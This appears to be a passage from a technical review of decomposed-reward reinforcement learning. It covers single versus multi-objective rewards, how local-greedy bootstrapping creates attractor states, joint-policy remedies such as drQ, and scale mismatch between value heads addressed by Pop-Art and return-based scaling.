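A broader argument for summing is that a single number can represent whatever the designer wants. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They treat reward as a single number, which "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and regard multi-objective learning as a special case of the general problem. Their proposal still allows separate heads, because an agent may break the problem into parts internally, including by learning to predict values.

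Multi-objective researchers reply that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, not the reverse as Silver and colleagues claim, because it is a list with one entry. They add that a fixed sum discards information the agent would need if its priorities changed, and that some preferences can't be expressed as a fixed sum.

One example is a designer who would never accept a higher risk of crashing, however much fuel it saved. Suppose a crash costs the lander 200 points compared with a safe landing. A manoeuvre that saves 3 points' worth of fuel is then worthwhile if it raises the crash risk by less than 1.5 percentage points. If a crash cost 200,000 points, the threshold would fall to 0.0015 percentage points, but no finite penalty would bring it to zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that preferences like this, in which one outcome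 is infinitely bad, need a two-part reward. The agent compares policies on safety first, and considers the other rewards only when safety is equal.

A large penalty may be good enough in practice. If a task has finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty will make the agent choose the policy that the two-part reward would favour. But the designer may not know how large the penalty has to be, and a very large one can make the values harder to learn, as in the block-pushing experiment by Saxena and colleagues.

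A hard limit on risk causes a different problem. Suppose a designer wants to use as little fuel as possible while keeping the crash risk at or below 1%. Of plans A and B, only A meets the limit. A third plan, C, never crashes but uses 60 units of fuel. The last two rows show the results when a coin toss decides whether the lander follows C or the original plan.

| Plan | Crash risk | Average fuel |
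| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5% | 50 |
| B | 2% | 10 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 0.25% | 55 |
| B or C, by coin toss | 1% | 35 |

The designer prefers plan A to plan B because B is too risky. But suppose one coin toss chooses between A and C, and another between B and C. Both tosses meet the limit on crash risk, and the one with B uses less fuel, so the designer prefers it. No weighted sum of crash risk and fuel can reproduce this reversal, because mixing each plan with C halves the difference between their scores without changing its sign.

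In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use a similar example to show that constraints can violate the axiom of independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option must not change their order. They prove that a single reward, based only on the latest step, can represent preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Besides independence, the preferences must rank every pair of options, contain no cycles, and treat any option ranked between two others as equal to some mixture of those two. The fifth axiom governs how preferences between futures carry over when the same step is added before each.

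The theorem shows which goals a single reward can express, but people can still disagree about whether a reasonable goal must obey the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting a single reward as enough for every goal rules out values that can't be compared. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a growing body of work that disputes whether one number is enough.

Keeping a list of rewards doesn't solve every problem of this kind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks have no suitable reward based only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues discuss one of its examples, in which an agent must take different actions in two states but may choose which action to take in which state. If a reward makes both arrangements optimal, then either action is optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both is optimal too. Splitting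 that reward into components and summing them would not help.

The same is true of an agent with separate heads that acts on their weighted sum. SAC-D can represent exactly the same preferences as SAC, however many components it predicts. To enforce a limit on crashes, it would need a different decision rule, such as one that rejects policies whose predicted crash risk is too high before comparing the fuel use of the rest.

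## Which policy each head is evaluating

The linear identity holds only when every head evaluates the same policy. The policy a head evaluates depends on which next-state action is used in its training target. The Hybrid Reward Architecture uses local-greedy bootstrapping, in which each head's target uses the action that is best for its own reward component, as if that head alone would control the agent from then on. This makes the composite value too high wherever the best action differs between heads, and it can leave an agent standing still within reach of its goals.

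### Adding up separate maxima

Suppose each component reward already includes its weight and sign. (Otherwise, a head that learned the raw number of crashes would treat crashing as its best future.) Under local-greedy bootstrapping, head i trains towards

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a').$$

These targets add up to $r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$, whereas Q-learning on the total reward would use $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_i Q_i(s',a')$. To compare the two, pick any action b. Each head's highest value is at least as large as its value for b, so the highest values add up to at least the composite value of b. This is true for every b, including the one with the highest composite value, and therefore

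$$\sum_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_i Q_i(s',a').$$

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every head. Suppose that, just above the pad, the lander's landing head gives 80 for firing the main engine and 50 for doing nothing, while its fuel head gives −10 and 0. The best composite value is 70, for firing the engine. The separate maxima add up to 80, which the lander could achieve only by firing the engine without burning fuel.

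More training does not remove the excess. Once the heads have converged, each holds the optimal value $Q_i^*$ for its own component, and

$$\sum_i Q_i^*(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a),$$

because the best policy for the total reward is only one of the policies each head could have chosen. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this bound for any non-negative weights. For a closely related kind of value function, *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the sum is exact in tasks that last a single step, where there is no later action for the heads to disagree about, but not in longer ones.

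The excess tends to be larger for actions that postpone a choice between goals, because each head's estimate can then still include the future reward from its own goal. This can change which action the agent chooses, which an excess of the same size for every action would not do.

### How an agent comes to wait forever

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An agent can take goal 1, take goal 2 or stay where it is, and taking either goal ends the episode. Suppose both goals are worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The first head values goal 1 at 1 and goal 2 at 0, since the episode would then be over. It values staying at 0.9, because it assumes that the agent will take goal 1 on the next step. The second head has the same values with the goals swapped. The summed values are 1 for either goal and 1.8 for staying, so the agent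 stays. Every later step presents the same choice, so the agent keeps staying and never earns anything, although it would have gone straight to a goal if it had followed either head alone.

The agent can wait even when the goals aren't equally good. With goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, staying has a composite value of $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$, and the agent waits whenever this is more than the larger reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would wait even if one goal were worth 98 and the other 1. Laroche and colleagues compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. They point out that tossing a coin would save the donkey, whose options are equally good, but breaking ties at random doesn't help the agent because it strictly prefers to wait.

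Their second example involves movement. An agent on a grid has a wall to its south and three fruits at equal distances to the north, east and west. Suppose each fruit is worth 1 and is two moves away, so each fruit's head values the agent's position at γ. If the agent bumps into the wall, it loses one step and stays where it is, so the composite value of doing this is 3γ². If it steps towards one fruit, it gets closer to that one but further from the other two, which gives γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall wins if

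$$3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3 \iff (2\gamma - 1)(\gamma - 1) < 0,$$

which is true for every γ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, the values are 2.43 for the wall and 2.36 for a step towards a fruit. On an open grid, the best route to all three fruits is worth only 1.88, so both estimates are too high, and the one for the useless action is further off.

Removing the wall wouldn't help this agent. At γ = 0.9 it would step towards a fruit, say the northern one. From there, eating the fruit on the next move has a composite value of 1 + 2γ⁴ = 2.31, but stepping back to the middle is worth 3γ² = 2.43, so the agent would pace back and forth without eating.

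Laroche and colleagues call a state like the middle square an attractor. By their definition, a state s is an attractor if

$$\max_{a} \sum_i Q_i^*(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_i \max_{a} Q_i^*(s,a).$$

The left side is the composite value of the best available action, and the right side is the composite value of losing one step and staying in s. An agent in an attractor will therefore stay there if any action allows it to. The paper notes that a set of states can trap an agent in the same way, so it keeps moving but never reaches a goal.

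They also prove that either of two conditions rules out attractors. The first is that no action is ever worse for any head than losing a turn. This can hold in scheduling, where work on one job doesn't undo another, but it fails in navigation, where a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. It also fails if reaching one goal ends the episode before the agent has reached the others. The second condition applies to deterministic tasks with no negative rewards, in which the agent can undo any action with another. Such a task has no attractors if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions the limit is one third, and a reward ten steps away then counts for less than a fifty-thousandth of its value. An agent without attractors will keep making progress, but it may still not find the best policy.

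### Three assumptions about the future

Local-greedy bootstrapping is one of three designs that Laroche and colleagues compare. In the second, each head assumes that the agent will act at random from the next step on. In the third, joint-policy bootstrapping, each head assumes the action with the highest composite value, which is the one the agent would really choose. (Their names for the three are egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning.) In the example with two goals worth 1, the designs give these composite values at a discount factor of 0.9:

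| Assumed next action | Value of staying | Value of taking a goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the head's own component | 1.8 | 1 |
| Random | 0.86 | 1 |
| Best for the composite value | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent moves when its heads evaluate either a random policy or the joint policy. In each design, all the heads evaluate the same policy, so the linear identity applies and there is no excess.

Random-policy values are correct values for a policy the agent doesn't follow. They are often good enough for navigation, because even a random walker tends to reach a fruit sooner if it starts closer. In the fruit task described earlier, van Seijen and colleagues tried both kinds of target, and the Hybrid Reward Architecture did best with random-policy heads. Its advantage over the ordinary deep Q-network in that task is therefore not evidence for local-greedy bootstrapping. Random-policy values work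 less well near danger, because an agent whose values assume random movement will avoid a narrow bridge even if it could cross safely.

Joint-policy heads have the strongest guarantee. If every head receives the full state, the heads' targets add up to exactly the Q-learning target for the total reward, so the composite value converges to the true optimum under the usual conditions. The guarantee no longer holds if each head receives only part of the state, such as the agent's position and one fruit, because that input doesn't determine the agent's next action. Making the prediction problems smaller doesn't always remove the guarantee, however. Russell and Zimdars found that some tasks allow much smaller state and action spaces for the separate value functions.

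Laroche and colleagues tested the three designs on Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, 75 of which each hold a fruit with probability one half. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts loses 10. A game ends when the player eats the last fruit or after 300 steps. On average, 37.5 points are available from fruit, and a player that moves at random scores about −80. Each fruit spot and each ghost had its own value function, stored as a table.

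| Assumed next action | Discount factor | Behaviour after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the head's own component | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Best for the head's own component | 0.9 | Stops near the centre and moves only to avoid ghosts |
| Random | 0.9 | Rarely eats all the fruits |
| Best for the composite value | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

The second row shows the attractor problem in an actual game. The player dodged ghosts perfectly but barely outscored a simple linear version of Q-learning. The learning had worked, because when values are stored in tables, each head converges to the optimum for its own reward component. The fault was in the target, so neither a larger network nor more experience would have corrected it.

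Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 fixed the problem, and this agent even learned slightly faster than the joint-policy one and finished games about 20 steps sooner. A short horizon makes the agent go for the nearest fruit, which is a good strategy in Pac-Boy. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every reward, the short-sighted agent did worse than the joint-policy agent, even when the joint-policy agent's noise had a hundred times the variance. At a discount factor of 0.4, a fruit six moves away is worth 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, which is as small as the standard deviation of the weaker noise, compared with 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9.

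A further experiment by Laroche and colleagues shows that local-greedy values are appealing because networks can learn them quickly, even though they are the wrong target. The researchers trained networks to predict values on a 5 by 5 grid with five fruits, using 1,000 example states labeled with the correct values. The optimal return depends on the best order in which to visit the fruits, and finding that order means comparing many routes. The local-greedy value is just the sum of $\gamma^{d}$ over the remaining fruits, where d is the distance to each. With perfect predictions, agents that followed the optimal values collected the fruits much more efficiently than local-greedy agents. With the trained networks, the local-greedy agents did better, and predicting each fruit's value separately made learning faster still. However, as γ approached 1, lengthening the horizon, the local-greedy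 agent's performance fell sharply because of attractors.

### From local Sarsa to decomposed-reward Q-learning

The remedy predates deep reinforcement learning. In the Q-decomposition of Russell and Zimdars, each subagent sends its Q-values for every action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. They showed in 2003 that the agent reaches the globally optimal policy if each subagent learns with the Sarsa algorithm, but generally does not if each uses Q-learning.

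Sarsa's target is $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. With a single learner, the difference is often minor because the learner controls the agent, but a subagent does not. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* that with Sarsa, each subagent learns which action the arbitrator chose, so all the subagents learn the value of the same behaviour. They add that GM-Sarsa, which Sprague and Ballard also published in 2003, is equivalent.

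Simpkins and Isbell's own method, Arbi-Q, avoids the problem by selecting one subagent at a time instead of adding up Q-values. An arbitrator learns from its own reward which subagent should choose the next action. In a small game in which a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf, Arbi-Q learned equally well whether the subagents used Sarsa or Q-learning. This fits the example with the two goals, where either head alone would have acted sensibly and only their sum favoured waiting. But the designer has to write the arbitrator's extra reward, and the arbitrator may also need to observe the full state.

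Local Sarsa also has a weakness, because its values include the effects of the random actions an agent has to try while it learns. Suppose an agent with four possible moves walks along the edge of a cliff, picks a move at random 10% of the time and loses 10 points if it falls. One of the four moves leads over the edge, so each step carries a 2.5% chance of a fall and an expected loss of 0.25 points. The cliff head will predict this loss even though the trained agent no longer explores and walks the same path safely. Exploring less wouldn't solve this, because the agent has to try actions it rarely prefers to learn accurate values for them.

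Juozapaitis and colleagues wanted heads that describe the finished agent, since they planned to use the component values to explain its choices. They adapted a 2004 algorithm by Kok and Vlassis, who had designed it for teams of cooperating agents, and called the result decomposed-reward Q-learning, or drQ. For each step of experience, with state s, action a, component rewards $r_i$ and next state s′, it makes two calculations:

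1. It finds the action with the highest composite value in the next state, $a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_i Q_i(s',a')$.
2. It moves every component value $Q_i(s,a)$ towards $r_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a^+)$.

The agent can still explore, because the target uses $a^+$ whatever the agent does next. The only difference from the Hybrid Reward Architecture is that all heads share one maximisation instead of each having its own.

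Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the algorithm stores its values in a table, every $Q_i(s,a)$ converges with probability 1 to $Q_i^{\pi^*}(s,a)$, the value of component i under the policy that is optimal for the total reward. The conditions are the standard ones for Q-learning. The agent must update every pair of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates $\alpha_t$ must satisfy

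$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

The first requirement on the rates keeps the steps large enough to correct any starting error, and the second makes them shrink fast enough for random noise to average out.

Existing convergence theorems cover the composite value, since it follows ordinary Q-learning. Those theorems require each update to bring the estimates closer to the correct values by a fixed factor. The component values don't have this property early on, because whenever the composite values change enough to alter $a^+$, the heads have a different policy to evaluate and their earlier progress may not help. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the property does hold after a finite number of updates. By then the composite values are accurate enough to identify the optimal actions, and the heads only have to learn the value of a fixed policy.

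The theorem refers to "the" optimal policy, but several policies can tie for optimal. In the example with two equal goals, the first head's value for staying is 0.9 if the agent will then take goal 1 and 0 if it will take goal 2. Both plans are optimal, and the composite value is 0.9 either way. The component values can converge only if the agent's choice between the two goals stops changing.

The theorem also doesn't extend to neural networks. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues offer a deep version based on the standard deep Q-network, with a store of past experience and a target network. It chooses $a^+$ using the target network's composite values and trains each head on its own squared error.

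### Two tests of local-greedy heads

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three agents that differed only in the action assumed for the next state. The first used the same best action for every head, as in drQ. The second used an action from the exploring policy, as in Sarsa. The third used local-greedy bootstrapping, in which each head assumes its own best action, as in the Hybrid Reward Architecture.

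The first test, Cliffworld, is a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. Each kind of reward has its own head. Gold is worth 10, the better treasure 15 and a fall from a cliff −10. Reaching a treasure, a cliff or the monster ends the episode. The best policy goes around a row of cliffs to the better treasure. Over five runs, the drQ and Sarsa agents learned this policy, but the local-greedy agent did not.

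The grid is small enough that Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each reward component under each agent's current policy. They compared the heads' predictions with these values throughout training. The average error fell almost to zero for drQ and Sarsa but remained large for the local-greedy agent.

The component values also showed where the local-greedy agent went wrong. In the square directly below the treasure, it moved right into a wall and repeated this until the episode ended. Moving up would have earned the treasure but ended the episode, so the gold head's value for that move was zero. For the other three moves, the gold head predicted a further reward, because the agent could still fetch the gold. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the treasure by one step lowers its value only from 15 to 14.85, so the agent prefers the wall if the gold head adds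 more than 0.15 points. This is the same kind of attractor as in the example with two goals.

Cliffworld is strong evidence that the target causes the failure. Each head was a linear function of the agent's position, with a separate input for every square, so it was effectively a lookup table. The failure therefore can't come from a shared trunk or from a network too small for the task.

The second test was Lunar Lander, with eight heads. Four were for crashing, landing and the two kinds of fuel, and the other four were for shaping rewards based on the craft's angle, leg contact, speed and distance from the pad. The drQ and Sarsa agents learned to land reliably. The local-greedy agent's policy got steadily worse, and the agent ended up preferring to crash, either by rising out of the frame or by tipping over and falling.

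Shortly before one crash, the agent did nothing when it should have fired the main engine. Its component values favoured doing nothing because this avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the agent crashes to end the episode quickly and avoid further penalties. The local-greedy target could produce this preference. The fuel head's estimate includes the full penalty for burning now but assumes no later burns. The landing head's estimate assumes that the craft can still be saved from the next step, with as much fuel as necessary, so it falls little if the agent does nothing now. At each step the penalty for burning appears to outweigh the benefit, until it is too late to land.

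The agents made seemingly opposite mistakes. The one in Cliffworld avoided finishing the episode, and the one in Lunar Lander finished too hastily. Heads for rewards assign higher values to actions that keep the episode going, while heads for penalties assign higher values to actions that end it. The sizes of the rewards determine which heads have more influence on the agent's choice.

### How small errors grow

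The lander experiment is harder to interpret than Cliffworld because it had a second problem. The huge positive predictions mentioned earlier came from the local-greedy agent's penalty heads. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced them to the interaction between bootstrapping and Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights.

Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been, so even a tiny gradient can produce a full-sized step early in training. A penalty head's predictions start near zero, and if the correct value is only slightly negative, a step that overshoots can make the prediction slightly positive. A bootstrapped target includes the head's own prediction for the next state, so the head then trains on this error. The error would not matter much if the head trained on the returns the agent actually received, since those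 are never positive for a penalty.

Local-greedy bootstrapping makes overestimation worse because each head uses its own highest prediction, which is often the one with the largest upward error. Suppose all four of the lander's actions are equally good and each of the eight heads has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of four such errors averages about 1.03, so eight separate maxima add about 8.2 to the composite target. If the agent instead sums the heads' predictions before choosing one shared action, their errors partly cancel. The summed errors have a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8, and the largest of four averages about 2.9. Shared selection still overestimates, as ordinary Q-learning does, but the excess grows with the square root of the number of heads rather than the number itself.

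Repeated bootstrapping then lets the errors accumulate. If every target adds an error of 0.05 to the error it inherits from the next state, the final error b satisfies b = 0.05 + 0.99b, so b = 5. The error would stop growing there with a table, but it can grow further with a network because the target can rise along with the prediction, as in the earlier example with values w and 2w.

Juozapaitis and colleagues used Adam for all three agents but report these runaway values only for the local-greedy one. Its poor landings have at least two possible causes, the wrong target and the growing errors, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Training the same agent with each penalty head's target capped at zero would help distinguish them. If it still crashed, the growing positive values could not be the whole explanation.

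### Joint-policy bootstrapping in later methods

Local-greedy bootstrapping comes from Q-learning, where taking a maximum over a few actions takes little compute. With continuous actions, every head would need its own search for the best action, or its own actor. An actor-critic method already has one actor and can use its action for all the heads, which is both correct and easier. SAC-D works this way, so MacGlashan and colleagues can apply the linear identity directly. Multi-critic methods that use PPO also largely avoid attractors, because their critics learn the values of the policy that collected the data and never take a maximum over actions.

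In *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) train a two-legged robot using a critic with a shared trunk and six heads, for rewards such as forward steps, low motor torque and staying upright. They explicitly replace the Hybrid Reward Architecture's update, in which the next action depends on the head, with one in which every head uses the action of the robot's actual policy. The robot walked better than it did with a single summed reward, but they didn't compare it with one trained using local-greedy heads, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of the new target. The method also changes the weights during training so that the robot first learns whatever currently comes easily.

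The heads must share the next action when they have to describe how the components vary together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, train a network called MD3QN to predict a joint distribution of returns instead of one average per component. For the lander, it might predict that a gentle approach usually lands with heavy fuel use and sometimes crashes with light fuel use. Each sample from the distribution lists the component returns from one possible future. If the landing return was based on one policy and the fuel return on another, the list would describe a future that couldn't happen. MD3QN therefore picks the next action with the highest expected total return and uses it for all the components. The same paper describes RD², a 2020 method that applies this rule to ordinary component values.

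Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated exact updates make the whole joint distribution converge to the correct one. If the agent instead keeps switching to the action with the highest expected total, they prove that the expected total converges to the optimal value, but they give no such guarantee for the separate components. The drQ theorem does cover the components, but only their averages and only when the values are stored in a table. MD3QN also outperformed the Hybrid Reward Architecture on Atari games, but the two methods differ both in whether they predict distributions and in how they choose the next action, so we can't tell from the scores how much each difference contributed.

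## Scale mismatch between heads

Joint-policy bootstrapping gives every head a correct target, but the targets can still differ enormously in size. A robot might earn about 1,000 points for walking and about 1 for keeping its body level. During training, the head with the largest errors dominates updates to the shared trunk, so the other heads may learn slowly or not at all. When the agent acts, the largest component values can outweigh the rest in the composite value.

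### How one head dominates the trunk

Suppose one head should predict a return of 1,000 and another a return of 1, and both predictions are 10% too high. The errors are 100 and 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at each output equals the error, so the first head's gradient is 1,000 times larger. Its squared error is a million times larger, at 10,000 compared with 0.01. Eliminating the second head's error would therefore lower the total loss by only one part in a million.

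The imbalance inside the trunk can be larger than the one at the outputs. If the trunk computes features h(s) and head i predicts $w_i^\top h(s)$ with error $e_i$, the gradient for a trunk weight θ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i e_i\, w_i^\top \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}.$$

Both $e_i$ and $w_i$ grow with the size of the target, since a head needs larger weights to produce 1,000 than to produce 1 from similar features. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In the example, the first head's effect on the trunk starts at about 1,000 times the second's and approaches a million times as the first head's weights grow.

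The scale mismatch matters more because the large head's errors rarely fall to zero soon in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing and returns are often random. If the walking return varies by 5% between episodes, even a perfect prediction of its mean leaves typical errors of 50, fifty times the entire return of the second component.

Heads with rewards of equal size can also differ in scale if their discount factors differ. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,000 with a discount factor of 0.999. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) found that the loss can differ by ten orders of magnitude between Atari games, and that it can rise or fall substantially during training. Heads balanced by hand at the start may therefore become unbalanced later.

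### Why Adam does not restore the balance

With a single head, Adam largely cancels the effect of the targets' scale, because it divides each update by a running measure of gradient size. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 also multiplies that measure by 1,000. With several heads, Adam still does this for the weights in each head's last layer, since they receive gradients only from that head.

A trunk weight receives the sum of the gradients from all heads. If two heads contribute $g_1$ and $g_2$, Adam's step, leaving out its momentum, is

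$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{g_1 + g_2}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate, v is a running average of $(g_1 + g_2)^2$ and ε is a small constant. Both gradients have the same divisor, so their ratio doesn't change. If $g_1$ stays near 1,000 and $g_2$ near 1, the second head accounts for about a thousandth of the step, just as it would without Adam. (Gradients that point in conflicting directions are a separate problem, which can also arise between heads of equal scale.)

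Schaul and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games. One version of their agent had a single value head. The other had ten heads on a shared trunk, covering five discount factors from 0 to 1, each with the game's raw rewards and with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. They trained both versions with Adam, with and without dividing each head's error by a scale factor σ, where

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

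Here R is the reward and G is the return. The discount factor γ varies because it is treated as zero on the last step of an episode. Suppose a component gives 1,000 points only at the end of each 100-step episode, with γ = 1 until then. Then σ is about 141. For a component that gives 1 point on the same schedule, σ is about 0.141. Dividing the errors of 100 and 0.1 by these factors gives 0.71 in both cases.

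The scaling made no meaningful difference with one head, but it greatly improved the ten-head agent, which otherwise did about as well as the one-head agent. It also made every head's predictions more accurate overall, including those of the heads that had previously dominated the loss. Adam was still necessary, since an otherwise similar agent trained with plain gradient descent played about as well as a random agent.

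This is good evidence of harm in the trunk, because the agent followed one head at a time. Since it never added up the heads' values, large ones could not have outweighed small ones when it chose an action. Schaul and colleagues ran each version only once per game, but a large difference across 57 games is unlikely to be luck. But all the heads concerned the same game score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scaling would help with rewards for different aims, such as speed and safety.

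### When large values decide every action

The Ms. Pac-Man agent stored its values in tables, so its heads shared no trunk, but the largest values still dominated its choice of actions. In an appendix, van Seijen and colleagues describe an early version whose score rose to about 10,000 points and then fell. The agent had trouble finishing levels because the ghost-avoidance values outweighed the values of the last few pellets. The problem grew worse as the agent learned more about the maze.

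The table values ranged from 0 to 1, and the agent multiplied them by 10 for an ordinary pellet and by −1,000 for a ghost. If a step towards the last pellet raises the pellet's table value by 0.02, it adds 0.2 points. But if the same step raises a distant ghost's table value by only 0.001, it subtracts 1 point, and the agent turns back. With fifty pellets in that direction, the step would add 10 points and the agent would keep going.

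Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by normalising the combined values of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. If the best move for points scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the last pellet makes a difference of 1 and the distant ghost a difference of 0.01. The new multiplier matches the ghost values to the new range, but the normalisation is the essential change because it stops the value of scoring points from shrinking as the pellets run out. With this fix, the agent's score kept rising.

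A large component value can be correct. If every head gave the exact value under the agent's own policy, prioritizing ghost avoidance over almost everything else would follow from the designer's weights. But the Pac-Man tables held values for a random policy, so they probably overstated the risk from ghosts, as in the earlier example of the narrow bridge.

Prediction errors can have the same effect even when the target is right. A 10% error in a value of 1,000 is 100 points. An error that is the same for every action doesn't affect the choice, but one that differs between actions can outweigh a component worth 1 point. Balancing the training loss doesn't solve this. The small component can reliably influence the agent only if the large head's errors in comparing actions are below about 1 point, or 0.1% of its value.

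### Rescaling targets while preserving predictions

The best-known remedy for the training problem is Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended it to several value heads, each with its own statistics. Head i predicts a normalised value $n_i$, and the algorithm converts this back to the original scale:

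$$n_i(s) = w_i^\top h(s) + b_i, \qquad V_i(s) = \sigma_i\, n_i(s) + \mu_i.$$

The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ come from running averages of the head's training targets $G_i$ and their squares:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu_i + \beta G_i, \qquad \nu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu_i + \beta G_i^2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\nu_i - \mu_i^2}.$$

The head then trains towards $(G_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$. A small β makes the averages change slowly.

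Updating these averages would by itself change every prediction. Suppose a head has σ = 10, μ = 0, b = 0 and a normalised output of 0.5 in some state, so it predicts a value of 5. If a newly discovered reward changes the statistics to σ′ = 100 and μ′ = 20, the same output would suddenly mean 70. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

$$w_i' = w_i\,\sigma_i/\sigma_i', \qquad b_i' = \big(b_i\sigma_i - (\mu_i' - \mu_i)\big)/\sigma_i'.$$

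The new normalised output is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, and 100 × (−0.15) + 20 is still 5. Training can then continue on the new scale without first repairing the old predictions. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this by training a network to read binary numbers, most of them below 1,024, with 65,535 appearing once every thousand examples. When they rescaled the targets without preserving the outputs, each large number caused high errors on the small ones that followed, while Pop-Art, which preserves them, did much better.

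Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent to play 57 Atari games, with one value head per game. The table gives its median score, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance.

| Rewards | Without Pop-Art | With Pop-Art |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipped to between −1 and 1 | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

The unclipped row shows how badly scale mismatch can affect a shared network. But Pop-Art also normalised the policy updates in this experiment, so every game had a similar influence on what the agent learned to do. The scores reflect both this effect and the benefit of balancing the value heads.

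Pop-Art can become unstable when rewards suddenly jump. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets when it reaches 1,000,000, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. In Schaul and colleagues' ten-head agent, Pop-Art's statistics jumped after these resets and performance repeatedly collapsed, whereas scale factors based on all past data kept training stable. Their version of Pop-Art was untuned and capped σ at 1,000, so a target of −1,000,000 would still be about −1,000 after normalisation, and a different cap might have helped. Across all the games, Pop-Art clearly improved the ten-head agent, but return-based scaling gave a far higher median score.

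Dividing by the size of recent prediction errors, which seems more direct, risks magnifying noise because the divisor shrinks as a head becomes more accurate. Schaul and colleagues showed this on a simple regression whose correct answer was always zero. Learning sped up at first, then the error jumped a thousandfold, and this cycle kept repeating.

### Value mappings and categorical losses

Another approach is to let each head learn its values on a different scale, which need not be linear. In Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, head i learns $\tilde Q_i = f_i(Q_i)$, where $f_i$ is a one-to-one function such as a logarithm. To choose an action, the agent reverses the mappings and adds up the results:

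$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i^{-1}\big(\tilde Q_i(s,a)\big).$$

A logarithm turns equal percentage errors into equal differences. Overestimating a return by 10% raises its natural logarithm by 0.095, whether the return is 1,000 or 1, so both heads in the earlier example would have the same error.

Averaging logarithms gives the wrong value when returns are random, however. If a return is equally likely to be 1 or 100, its mean is 50.5, but the average of the two logarithms corresponds to a return of 10. The algorithm avoids this by updating in two steps, with separate step sizes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. It first moves the value towards its ordinary target $U_i = r_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a^+)$, where $a^+$ is the action with the highest composite value, and then maps the result:

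$$\hat U_i = Q_i + \beta_1 (U_i - Q_i), \qquad \tilde Q_i \leftarrow \tilde Q_i + \beta_2 \big(f_i(\hat U_i) - \tilde Q_i\big).$$

Fatemi and Tavakoli prove that the composite value converges to the optimum when the values are stored in tables. The proof requires, among other conditions, that each mapping's slope stay between two positive limits. A logarithm can meet this condition over a limited range, but it becomes very flat for large returns. The difference between 1,000 and 1,001 shrinks to about 0.001, which makes it hard for a head to distinguish two good actions.

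They therefore tested a mapping that is logarithmic for small returns and linear above about 1. On 55 Atari games, an agent using it generally outperformed the worse of a purely logarithmic agent and an ordinary deep Q-network, and was competitive with the better one. The test provides little evidence about mismatched heads because it had only two components, for positive and negative rewards, and both used the same mapping. On the linear part of the mapping, errors on a return of 1,000 would still be about 1,000 times as large as errors on a return of 1.

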